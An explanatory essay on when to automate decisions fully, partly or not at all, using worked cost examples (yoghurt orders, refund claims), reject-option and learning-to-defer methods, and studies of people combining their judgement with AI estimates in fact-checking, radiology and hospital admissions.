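# Deciding which decisions to automate fully and which to leave to people

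## The choice and the ways to divide a decision

Decision automation means letting a machine, today usually software, make choices that people would otherwise make. Some of it is so old that hardly anyone notices it. Card companies use software to check for fraud because payments are too fast and numerous for people to handle, and computers carry out most stock trading. Crowston and Bolici (2019), in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, trace the more recent spread to two changes. First, more work now arrives in digital form, so software can both read a request and act on it. Second, machine-learning systems learn the link between inputs and outputs from past examples, rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so they can make decisions for which nobody could state the rule.

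For many decisions, organisations therefore face a question that used to have an obvious answer: should a machine decide, should a person, or should the two share the work, and if so, how?

### What counts as one decision

Whether to automate a whole job has no sensible answer, though people usually ask the question that way, because software may do well at one of the job's tasks and be useless at another. Crowston and Bolici's running example is the computer support specialist, a job for which the US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 16 tasks, including answering users' questions and overseeing the daily running of the systems.

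Even a task is too large a unit for deciding what to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models each task as a bundle of separate decisions, because the software may be accurate enough for some of them but not others. Answering a support question, for instance, involves deciding what has gone wrong, whether to apply the fix remotely, and whether the problem needs a more senior colleague.

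The useful unit to consider for automation is a class of decisions, meaning a kind of choice that recurs with the same sort of information and the same possible actions. Approving refunds and reordering products are such classes, but running the returns desk is not. Repetition matters because it lets an organisation count errors, whereas a firm deciding whether to buy a competitor has no comparable decisions to count.

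Crowston and Bolici describe a drawback of dividing work this way. Specialists who answer users' questions also learn from them, since a change in the kinds of complaint is often a sign that something in the system has changed. If software answers all the questions, the specialists need another way to notice such changes.

### Five arrangements

Every evening, a supermarket has to decide how many pots of strawberry yoghurt to order for one of its shops. Retailers call each distinct product a stock keeping unit, or SKU, so the large and small pots of the same yoghurt are two SKUs. The order depends on a forecast, which is a prediction of a quantity or event that nobody yet knows, in this case the number of pots shoppers will buy before the next delivery. If the forecast is 40 pots, the shop wants 6 to spare, and 12 are already on the shelf, the order is 34. The forecast is separate from the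 decision, since a shop that cared more about avoiding empty shelves than avoiding waste would order more on the same forecast.

There are five ways to divide this decision between the software and the shop's dairy manager.

| Arrangement | Who settles the quantity | If the manager does nothing tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The manager, without a machine forecast | No order goes out |
| Advice | The manager, after seeing the machine's proposal | No order goes out |
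| Override | The machine, unless the manager changes its figure | The machine's order goes out |
| Selective automation | The machine for routine SKUs, the manager for the others | Routine orders go out and the others wait |
| Full automation | The machine | Every order goes out |

When the person decides alone, the manager looks at the shelf, thinks about the weekend and writes down a number. Organisations seldom ask for evidence that this works well, because they have always done it this way. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a mock policy paper that treats human deciders as a risky new technology, points out how inconsistent they are. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71 percent. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two ratings had a correlation of only 0.63,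 where 1 would be perfect consistency. Its serious point is that leaving a decision with a person is also a choice and needs the same tests of accuracy, consistency and bias as automating it.

Advice and override look alike on a screen. In both, the software proposes 34 and the manager can change it to 50. They differ in what happens when the manager does nothing. Under advice, no figure takes effect until the manager acts, which is reasonable for fifty SKUs but unworkable for several thousand. Under override, the software's figure takes effect unless the manager changes it, so the manager acts only on the SKUs where it looks wrong.

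Selective automation also spares the manager most of the work, but here a rule picks the orders the manager reviews. The software might send the manager any order for a new product with no sales history, or any order above 200 pots. The choice of rule matters a lot, because the manager never sees a bad order that the rule doesn't flag.

Under full automation, the machine makes and carries out every decision of a given kind, and no one reviews the individual orders beforehand. People still set the goal, which for yoghurt means deciding how often the shelf may be empty and how much waste is acceptable. They also audit the results and can switch the system off. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) explain in the textbook chapter *Automation* that this remaining role becomes more critical as automation approaches its maximum, because an automated error may persist until a person steps in.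 A policy of automating whatever can be automated also leaves people with an odd collection of duties that designers found hard or expensive to automate.

Researchers have drawn finer scales of machine autonomy, some with ten levels, but these five arrangements cover most of what an organisation has to choose between. An organisation can use more than one, so the same supermarket can fully automate its decisions about yoghurt but take only advice from the machine on Christmas puddings.

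Cost is one reason to expect many decisions to be partly automated. Li and colleagues estimate that good accuracy in an AI system is fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. A firm that minimises cost will therefore often accept less than near-perfect accuracy and pay people to handle the rest. Applying their model to 420 visual tasks that computer vision could in principle do, Li and colleagues calculate that an individual firm would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 percent of the wages paid for those tasks, mostly through partial automation.

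They regard this as lasting, which may be too strong. They also report that the share rises sharply when many firms split the fixed cost of one system, and that the systems then take over most of each task they are used for. A firm that can buy an accurate model off the shelf also does not have to pay for the steep part of the cost curve.

### From air traffic control to parole boards

The question took its modern form in aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, written for the US board planning the country's air navigation, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists considered what human controllers should do in a future system. They described four possibilities, from a fully automatic system without operators to one in which people kept most of the critical tasks, helped by better displays and computers. They thought that choosing among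 these required knowing what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, so they listed both.

People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, repetitive work, storing something briefly and then erasing it completely, deductive reasoning and calculation, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The obvious way to use one is to give each function to whichever does it better. Hornbæk and colleagues think this strategy sounds good in theory but is difficult to carry out.

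In their 1951 report, Fitts and his co-workers warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day be able to do. They also doubted that people could watch an automatic system and take over when it failed, because people grow bored and inattentive during long inactivity, and a controller who has not followed the air traffic cannot make an intelligent decision about it. They proposed that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

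They also had a principle for dividing work among the people themselves, which was that the best-informed person should decide, other things being equal. Pilots know about the ice on their wings and the fuel in their tanks, so they should make the decisions that depend on those facts. Controllers on the ground know about traffic over a wide area, so they should plan its flow. This principle depends on who knows what in a given situation rather than on what people in general are good at, and it has held up much better than the list.

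Three years later Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether professionals or formulas are better at predicting things about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. This question was narrower, and he could answer it with data. A professional weighs the facts in their head, which Meehl called clinical prediction. A formula combines them by a fixed procedure, which may be as simple as adding up points.

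*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) looks back on studies that compared predictions by formulas and by professionals. Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the professional. In the earliest, from 1928, a sociologist counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 Illinois parolees had. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test results, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record matched the counsellors for women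 and beat them for men.

The book annoyed many clinicians, whose further studies reached the same result. Grove later led a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two were about level in another 64, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. "Clearly" here meant a gap roughly as large as that between 60 and 50 percent correct. In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more. The 8 exceptions had no field or profession in common, which disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where human judgement is reliably better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full publication, put the formula's average advantage at about 10 percent.

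This evidence is about as consistent as any in psychology, but it answers a limited question. The studies compared accuracy and did not measure the consequences of errors. They also compared a person with a formula, so they provide little evidence about giving people a formula's advice, letting them override it, or automating only some decisions. They did not show that people have nothing to contribute. One older study predicted the outcome of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. The formula's 30 inputs were ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were highly interpretive. The formula identified 85 percent of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49 percent. So people could supply the observations, and a simple sum could still combine them better than the staff did. The 1951 list treats "judgement" as one human ability,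 but it includes at least two, making observations and combining them, and a machine can be better at the second.

### Abilities that move

A deeper problem with the list is that its entries change. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine learning is induction on a very large scale.

Forecasting world events shows how quickly this can now happen. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of putting probabilities on questions about politics, economics and the like. Researchers score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters had a clear lead, scoring 0.081 against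 0.101 for the best AI model. The institute projected that the models would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they probably had by July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's standing test of such forecasts.

Matches on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems point the same way (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, too small to tell from chance, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks the best language models are close to the best people, having written a year earlier that they could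 not compete (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

Not everyone accepts that the two are level. Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench uses a frozen human baseline and leaves out the discussion and updating through which superforecasters normally work. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gap, but a much weaker reason to doubt which side is ahead. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the machines still need testing on related kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

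A firm that decided in the spring of 2025 to reserve such forecasts for people, because people were better at them, had good evidence for its rule. Little more than a year later, that evidence no longer held. But a new model does not change how long yoghurt keeps or how many years it takes to find out that a loan is bad, so the properties of a decision are a steadier guide to whether to automate it than the abilities of the person or model making it.

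They are not permanent either. Software cannot use an enquiry that a customer makes in person, but it can if the customer types the same enquiry into a form, so less is known only to the staff as an organisation records more. They also do not remove the need to measure how accurate the person and the machine are, but they change more slowly, and an organisation can usually see them changing.

### Five properties of a decision

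Private information is relevant information that the person has but the model's data do not contain. For example, the dairy manager knows that the car park will be shut on Saturday.

Volatility is how much the predicted quantity moves. The type of movement matters a great deal. It can be predictable (more ice cream sold in July), random (nine customers one Tuesday and six the next) or lasting (fewer customers after a rival shop opens across the road).

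Stakes are the size of the loss if the decision is wrong. They are best considered together with reversibility, which is whether the organisation can undo the decision, how fast and at what cost. For example, a shop can pay a wrongly refused refund the next day, but it can't restore yoghurt that has spoiled.

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and clear evidence of whether it was right. It is a few days for a yoghurt order and may be years for a loan.

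Adversarial input is information supplied or shaped by someone who gains if the decision is wrong. For example, a customer might support a refund claim with a photograph of a broken vase when their own vase is intact.

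## Comparing the expected cost of machine, person and both together

A wrong decision costs money whoever makes it, and a person's time costs money even when the decision is right. The basic rule for choosing between a machine and a person counts both. An organisation should automate a decision when:

machine's error rate × cost of an error < person's error rate × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

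Each side is an expected cost, which is the average cost per decision over many decisions of the same kind.

Suppose a shop could settle refund claims with software that gets 4 percent of them wrong. A member of staff gets 3 percent wrong but needs ten minutes per claim, which costs $5. Over a hundred claims, the shop would pay $500 for staff time and avoid one error, so the staff are worth paying for only if an error costs more than $500. If the typical claim is for a $60 kettle, the software should decide, even though it makes more mistakes.

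The break-even figure is the cost of the person's time divided by the gap between the two error rates, so a small change in the gap can change the figure a lot. If a new version of the software gets 3.5 percent wrong, the figure doubles to $1,000. If the software gets 3 percent or fewer wrong, there is no break-even figure, and the staff cost more than they save however expensive an error is. High stakes are a reason to use whichever makes fewer errors, and that may be the software.

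Using the rule requires measuring the person's error rate as well as the software's. A short trial will probably underestimate the person's rate, because reviewers make more mistakes as they tire. The rule in this form also assumes that all errors cost the same. If wrongly refusing a claim loses a customer and wrongly paying one loses $60, the shop should multiply the rate of each kind of error by its cost and add the results.

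### From one rule per class to one per case

An average error rate can combine cases with very different error rates. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 refund claims are hard, perhaps because the receipt is missing. The software gets 20 percent of these wrong and the staff 8 percent. On hard claims, the staff are worth their $5 per claim if an error costs more than about $42. If the overall error rates are still 4 percent for the software and 3 percent for the staff, the software makes 20 errors on the 900 easy claims and the staff would make 22.

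| Who decides | Errors per 1,000 claims | Cost of staff time | Total cost if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | 40 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Staff decide every claim | 30 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Staff decide the 100 hard claims, software the rest | 28 | $500 | $3,300 |

Under the class-wide rule, comparing $100 with $500 leads the shop to automate everything. Selective automation saves another $700. It also results in fewer errors than the staff would make alone, because the software is slightly more accurate on easy claims.

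To do this, the shop needs a way to recognise a hard claim before anyone has decided it. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out the standard method in 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the reject option, which lets software decline to classify a case. The software multiplies the estimated probability that its answer is wrong by the cost of an error, and passes the case on if the result is more than the cost of doing so. With errors at $100 and staff time at $5, it would pass on every claim with more than a 5 percent chance of error, assuming the staff are always right. If they get 8 percent of the hard claims wrong, passing one on costs $13 on average, and the threshold rises to 13 percent.

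Chow's rule depends on the software's probabilities being calibrated, which means that they match how often it is right. Of the claims it marks as 90 percent certain, it should get 90 percent right. Suppose it reports 95 percent certainty for a group of claims but gets only 80 percent of them right. The shop will then automate claims that cost an average of $20 each in errors, when the staff could handle them for $13. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer.

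Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair if the organisation has past cases with known answers. It can group them by the probability the software gave, work out how often the software was right at each level, and replace the original figures with those rates. It has to repeat this as the cases change. Calibration alone does not make software useful. If 65 percent of claims are valid, software that gives every claim a 65 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

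Chow's rule also treats the cost of passing a case on as fixed, although people may struggle with the same cases as the software. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a vase is broken, the staff will have to guess too, and the shop pays $5 for the guess. Learning-to-defer methods address this by using records of both people's and the machine's decisions, so that a case goes to a person only when the person is likely to do better. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, trace the approach to work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. They point out that it assumes the way people decide is fixed, and that the machine passes on a case without sharing its own information about it.

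Sometimes the person decides which cases go to the machine. A traveller might let an AI agent book holidays but never business trips, which have to follow the employer's rules. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that the agent with the best results across all trips can then be far worse for the traveller than one designed for the trips it will get. The cost comparison should therefore use the machine's error rate on the cases it receives, which may be quite different from its rate on a general test.

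### A person who sees the machine's estimate

When a machine advises a person, the expected cost is the assisted person's error rate times the cost of an error, plus the cost of their time. The separate error rates of the person and the machine are not enough to calculate the assisted rate, because it also depends on how the person uses the advice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a way to compare the accuracy of a machine deciding alone with that of a person who sees the machine's prediction. The method suits any decision with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The machine gives a calibrated probability, x, that the statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The machine alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever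 is larger. If x is 0.9 and V(0.9) is 0.85, asking a person lowers accuracy from 90 to 85 percent, so the machine should decide. If x is 0.5, the machine can only guess, and anyone who knows something about the subject will do better.

Once researchers have measured V and know how often the machine gives each value of x, they can calculate the accuracy of any scheme that automates some cases and passes the rest to people, without running a new experiment for each scheme. This assumes that what people see affects their accuracy only through the probability it implies. The wording must not matter, and an estimate of 0.7 must have the same effect as a message that the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

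The statements came from a database of claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. About 65 percent were true. The machine was GPT-4o, which was a leading language model in mid-2024 and had no web access. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements after seeing GPT-4o's estimate. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

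These people got 73.5 percent of the statements right and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3 percent, but the people and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When the estimate was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied GPT-4o.

People gave the machine's estimate too little weight relative to their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues found that this was mostly because they overrated themselves, not because they underrated the machine. Of the statements that people called certainly true, 16 percent were false. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the machine. This part of the analysis needs stronger assumptions than the measurement of V, including that everyone combines the two sources of information in the same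 way.

People also made less effort when the machine's estimate was more certain. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5. Such a drop could make it better to hide the estimate, but here the loss was small, and the estimate helped people more than the research they skipped would have.

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. Two used selective automation, in which GPT-4o alone judged the statements where its confidence was fairly high.

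| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the machine's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People with a simplified estimate (one of three values) | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| Selective automation, people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people with the estimate | 74.9% |

The best arrangement automated every statement with an estimate below 0.33 or above 0.69 and left the rest to people, who saw the estimate. Showing the estimate added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the right statements to people. An estimate close to 0.5 tells a person little.

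The cost rule further weakens the case for assistance. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, selective automation took about 16 seconds of a person's time per statement without the estimate and 20 seconds with it. At a wage of $15 an hour, 16 seconds cost about 7 cents. Selective automation without the estimate was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o alone, which justifies the expense if an error costs more than about $5. Adding the estimate takes four more seconds per statement and may not improve accuracy.

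Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a better way of combining the two opinions would have done more. They fitted a statistical formula to people's answers and the machine's estimates, and it reached 75.3 percent, hardly better than selective automation. The people in this experiment had little to add on the statements where the machine was confident.

The predictions from the July data came within 1.6 percentage points of the September results for all five arrangements. The method's assumption did not hold exactly, since people who saw no estimates did somewhat better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the machine also tend to be easy for people. The method still predicted better than the usual approach in learning to defer, which assumes that a person's accuracy on a case stays the same no matter which other cases the machine handles. When people know that the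 machine settles all the statements that are probably true, they can infer that the rest are more often false. For one such scheme, the usual approach predicted 61.2 percent accuracy on the remaining statements, while the calculation from V predicted 65.3 percent.

Because GPT-4o is now old, the August 2026 version repeats the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which could search the web. It keeps the V measured in 2024 and changes only the machine's estimates. The newer model alone gets 86.4 percent right. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of 20 apparent errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The best arrangement still sends 13.9 percent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but it beats full automation by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 before. Much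 of this fall comes from sending people fewer statements. The gain per statement sent to a person falls less steeply, from about 5 points to about 3.

Requiring a person to make every decision now lowers accuracy much more than it used to. With GPT-4o, people who saw the estimate were about as accurate as the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their calculated accuracy is 83.0 percent, 3.4 points below the model's. People may have learned to trust AI more since 2024, which would narrow the gap, but the calculation can't account for this.

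### Professionals in radiology

The fact-checkers were amateurs working for small sums, so experts might use a machine's estimates better. Two of the same economists and other colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions from an AI system did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did.

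Moehring gave more detail in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). More than 225 radiologists used a system trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays. The system alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most would have improved by copying it. They moved their assessments towards its predictions. This helped when the predictions were confident, especially that a patient did not have the condition, but when the predictions were uncertain, the radiologists did worse than without the system.

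The radiologists' main mistake was giving the AI's prediction too little weight, while the fact-checkers' was giving their own judgment too much. In a simple formula for combining two pieces of evidence, a weight of 1 means taking the evidence at face value. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction 0.26. The fact-checkers gave their own judgment 1.6 and the AI's prediction 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experts may know how good they are and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it, but two experiments can't settle whether this is right.

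The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, and the physician Eric Topol took up this idea in an editorial, where they called for a clear separation of roles (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025).

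An experiment covers only a short period, however, and working habits can change. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI system for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the cases the AI flagged as positive, but only 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them. These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy, so the radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking it carefully. Either way, an organisation that has measured how its staff use a machine's advice should measure it again after a year.

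### When combinations won and lost

A much larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

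The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread between individual results. That is a medium to large gain, though the researchers found signs that journals favour studies with such gains. The combinations did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. Many companies and researchers report only the comparison with people alone, which can make an assistant look valuable when the AI would have done better without the person.

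The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but where the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI. One research team tested both situations with the same screen layout, pool of participants and AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

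Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it directly. But in practice, organisations mostly want AI for tasks it does better than their staff, and on those tasks the combinations did worse than the AI alone.

When people chose from fixed options, combinations of person and AI did worse by 0.27. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combinations did better by 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation is unexplained, so the averages are a poor guide to any single task.

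All these experiments predate GPT-4o, and most of the AI systems in them were weaker than today's. The difference between the two situations will probably hold longer than the overall average, because it depends on whether the person or the machine performs better, not on a particular system. On tasks where the machine has since overtaken people, a person and machine who together used to do better than either alone may now do worse than the machine alone.

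Only three of the experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to rely on. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A rule then chose which aspects should also use human ratings, favouring those that mattered most for the final score and on which the model's rating left the most doubt. With 20 to 30 percent of the human ratings, the method predicted the final review scores about as well as it did with all of them. Human reviewers gave those scores, so the test measured how closely the method matched the reviewers, not whether the reviewers judged the papers correctly.

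### When the person and the machine know the same things

The radiologists' habit of treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own can do more harm than it seems. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who don't. If only one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is just 6.5 percent, because far more people are healthy than ill. If both do, and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83 percent. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds no information. The chance is still 6.5 percent, so a doctor who assumes independence will treat a patient who is probably healthy.

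Their model works out when this habit makes the machine better off without the person. It describes evidence by its precision, a measure of strength that is higher when the evidence is less noisy. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's own evidence and a that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected loss, which is the average squared error, is then:

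- person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- person with the AI's estimate: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The last term is the penalty for overlap, including the harm from counting shared evidence twice. With no overlap, it is zero and the assisted person always does best. Otherwise, the best option depends on how strong the AI is. If p and h are equal, the formulas give the following results, with the AI's strength as a multiple of the person's.

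| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI strength up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI strength below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps the person. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because they lose more from double-counting shared information than they gain from new information. Above a second threshold, which is 75 percent in this example, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the decision should pass straight from the person to the machine once the machine is stronger.

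In this model, a perfectly rational person who sees the AI's estimate always does at least as well as the AI alone, because they can allow for the overlap. But the model leaves out the $5 cost of the person's time. With that cost included, even a perfectly rational person is worth replacing if they add less than $5 of value, so the machine alone becomes the best choice at a lower strength than the table shows.

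The model also assumes one particular kind of mistake, and people make others. The fact-checkers' unaided answers correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's estimates (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), but the fact-checkers did worse than the machine where it was confident because they overrated themselves. Amin and colleagues haven't measured overlap in a real workplace yet, so a manager can't look up the figure for a given job.

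They argue that if people don't get better at using AI, automation eventually becomes the best choice as AI improves. This slightly overstates the result, even within their model. A more capable AI extracts more from the records it can access, but its evidence can't be stronger than what those records contain. If most of what the person knows isn't in them, automation may never become the best choice.

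## Information that the person has and the model lacks

Meehl's comparisons favoured formulas, but he also gave the best-known reason to ignore one. A formula with a good record predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should bet against the formula.

Private information is seldom as good as knowing that a man has a broken leg, which is easy to confirm and settles the matter whatever else is going on in his life. A dairy manager who knows that the car park will be shut on Saturday can expect fewer customers, but has to guess whether that means selling 5 fewer pots of yoghurt or 20, and that guess will have its own error.

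### When acting on knowledge reduces error

Let e be the error in the machine's forecast (the forecast minus what then happens), and let h be the amount a person adds to the forecast. The error after the adjustment is e + h. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers scatters around its average, and for the adjusted errors it is:

var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h)

The covariance, cov(e, h), is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But every adjustment also adds its own scatter, var(h). The errors therefore shrink only if:

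cov(e, h) < −½ var(h)

The same condition is easier to read as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between e and h must be below −½ × SD(h) / SD(e), where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

If the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 10 pots and the manager's adjustments have one of 6, the adjustments reduce the spread of the errors only if their correlation with the machine's errors is below −0.3.

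| Correlation between the machine's error and the adjustment | SD of errors with the full adjustment | SD of errors with the best fraction of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 | 10.0 (none of it) |
| −0.2 | 10.6 | 9.8 (a third) |
| −0.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 (half) |
| −0.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 (five-sixths) |

A manager with a correlation of −0.2 does know something, since the adjustments tend to go in the right direction, but they are too large and make the forecasts worse. If the shop applied a third of each adjustment, the forecasts would improve slightly. The shop can estimate the right fraction from a record of past forecasts, adjustments and sales.

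Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, derive the condition to interpret a large retail experiment, where the managers' adjustments met it. They also point out that better accuracy doesn't prove that a person has private information. If the software always forecasts five pots too many, a manager can improve the forecast by subtracting five, but a simple change to the code would do the same.

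### Testing for knowledge that the data do not contain

Comparing a person's accuracy with a machine's can't reveal private information either. Someone may know an important extra fact and still do worse overall, because they handle all the other facts badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that avoids this problem:

1. Collect past cases, with the model's inputs, the person's decision and what happened afterwards.
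2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible. An algorithm that uses only those inputs can't tell the two apart.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two decisions, then count the errors across all the pairs.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, say 1,000.
5. Compare the person's actual number of errors with the numbers after swapping.

If the person used nothing beyond the model's inputs, chance determined which case in a pair got which decision, so the real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones. If the real decisions do better than nearly all the swapped ones, the person was telling apart cases that look the same to the model.

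Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit each one. Hospitals also have a simple formula for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of a discharge.

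The physicians admitted 86 percent of the patients and made the right decision for 55 percent. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 percent and caught 98 percent of the patients with bad outcomes, while the physicians caught 99 percent. Based on these figures, a hospital might well let the formula decide.

The test gave a different result. In 956 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would not have changed how many were correct, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed it and sent home the one who didn't. They would have got about 22 right by guessing.

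So the physicians knew something that the nine inputs left out, possibly whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. But hospital records often list a patient's medicines, so the hospital could often add a tenth input instead of relying on the physician to override the formula. The test compares people with a particular set of data, so passing it doesn't show that software could never obtain the missing information.

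Another risk is that the decision affected the outcome, since a patient in a hospital bed is more likely to get urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues think this matters little here, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment. The test is also hard to use with rich data, because many patients match on nine coarse measures but hardly any two match on thousands.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with this by replacing identical pairs with larger groups of cases. No model of a chosen type can predict how outcomes differ within a group. For each group, a separate simple formula then predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. If the judgement has no linear relationship with the outcome, the formula gives it a weight of zero, so people influence the prediction only in groups where their judgement improves it.

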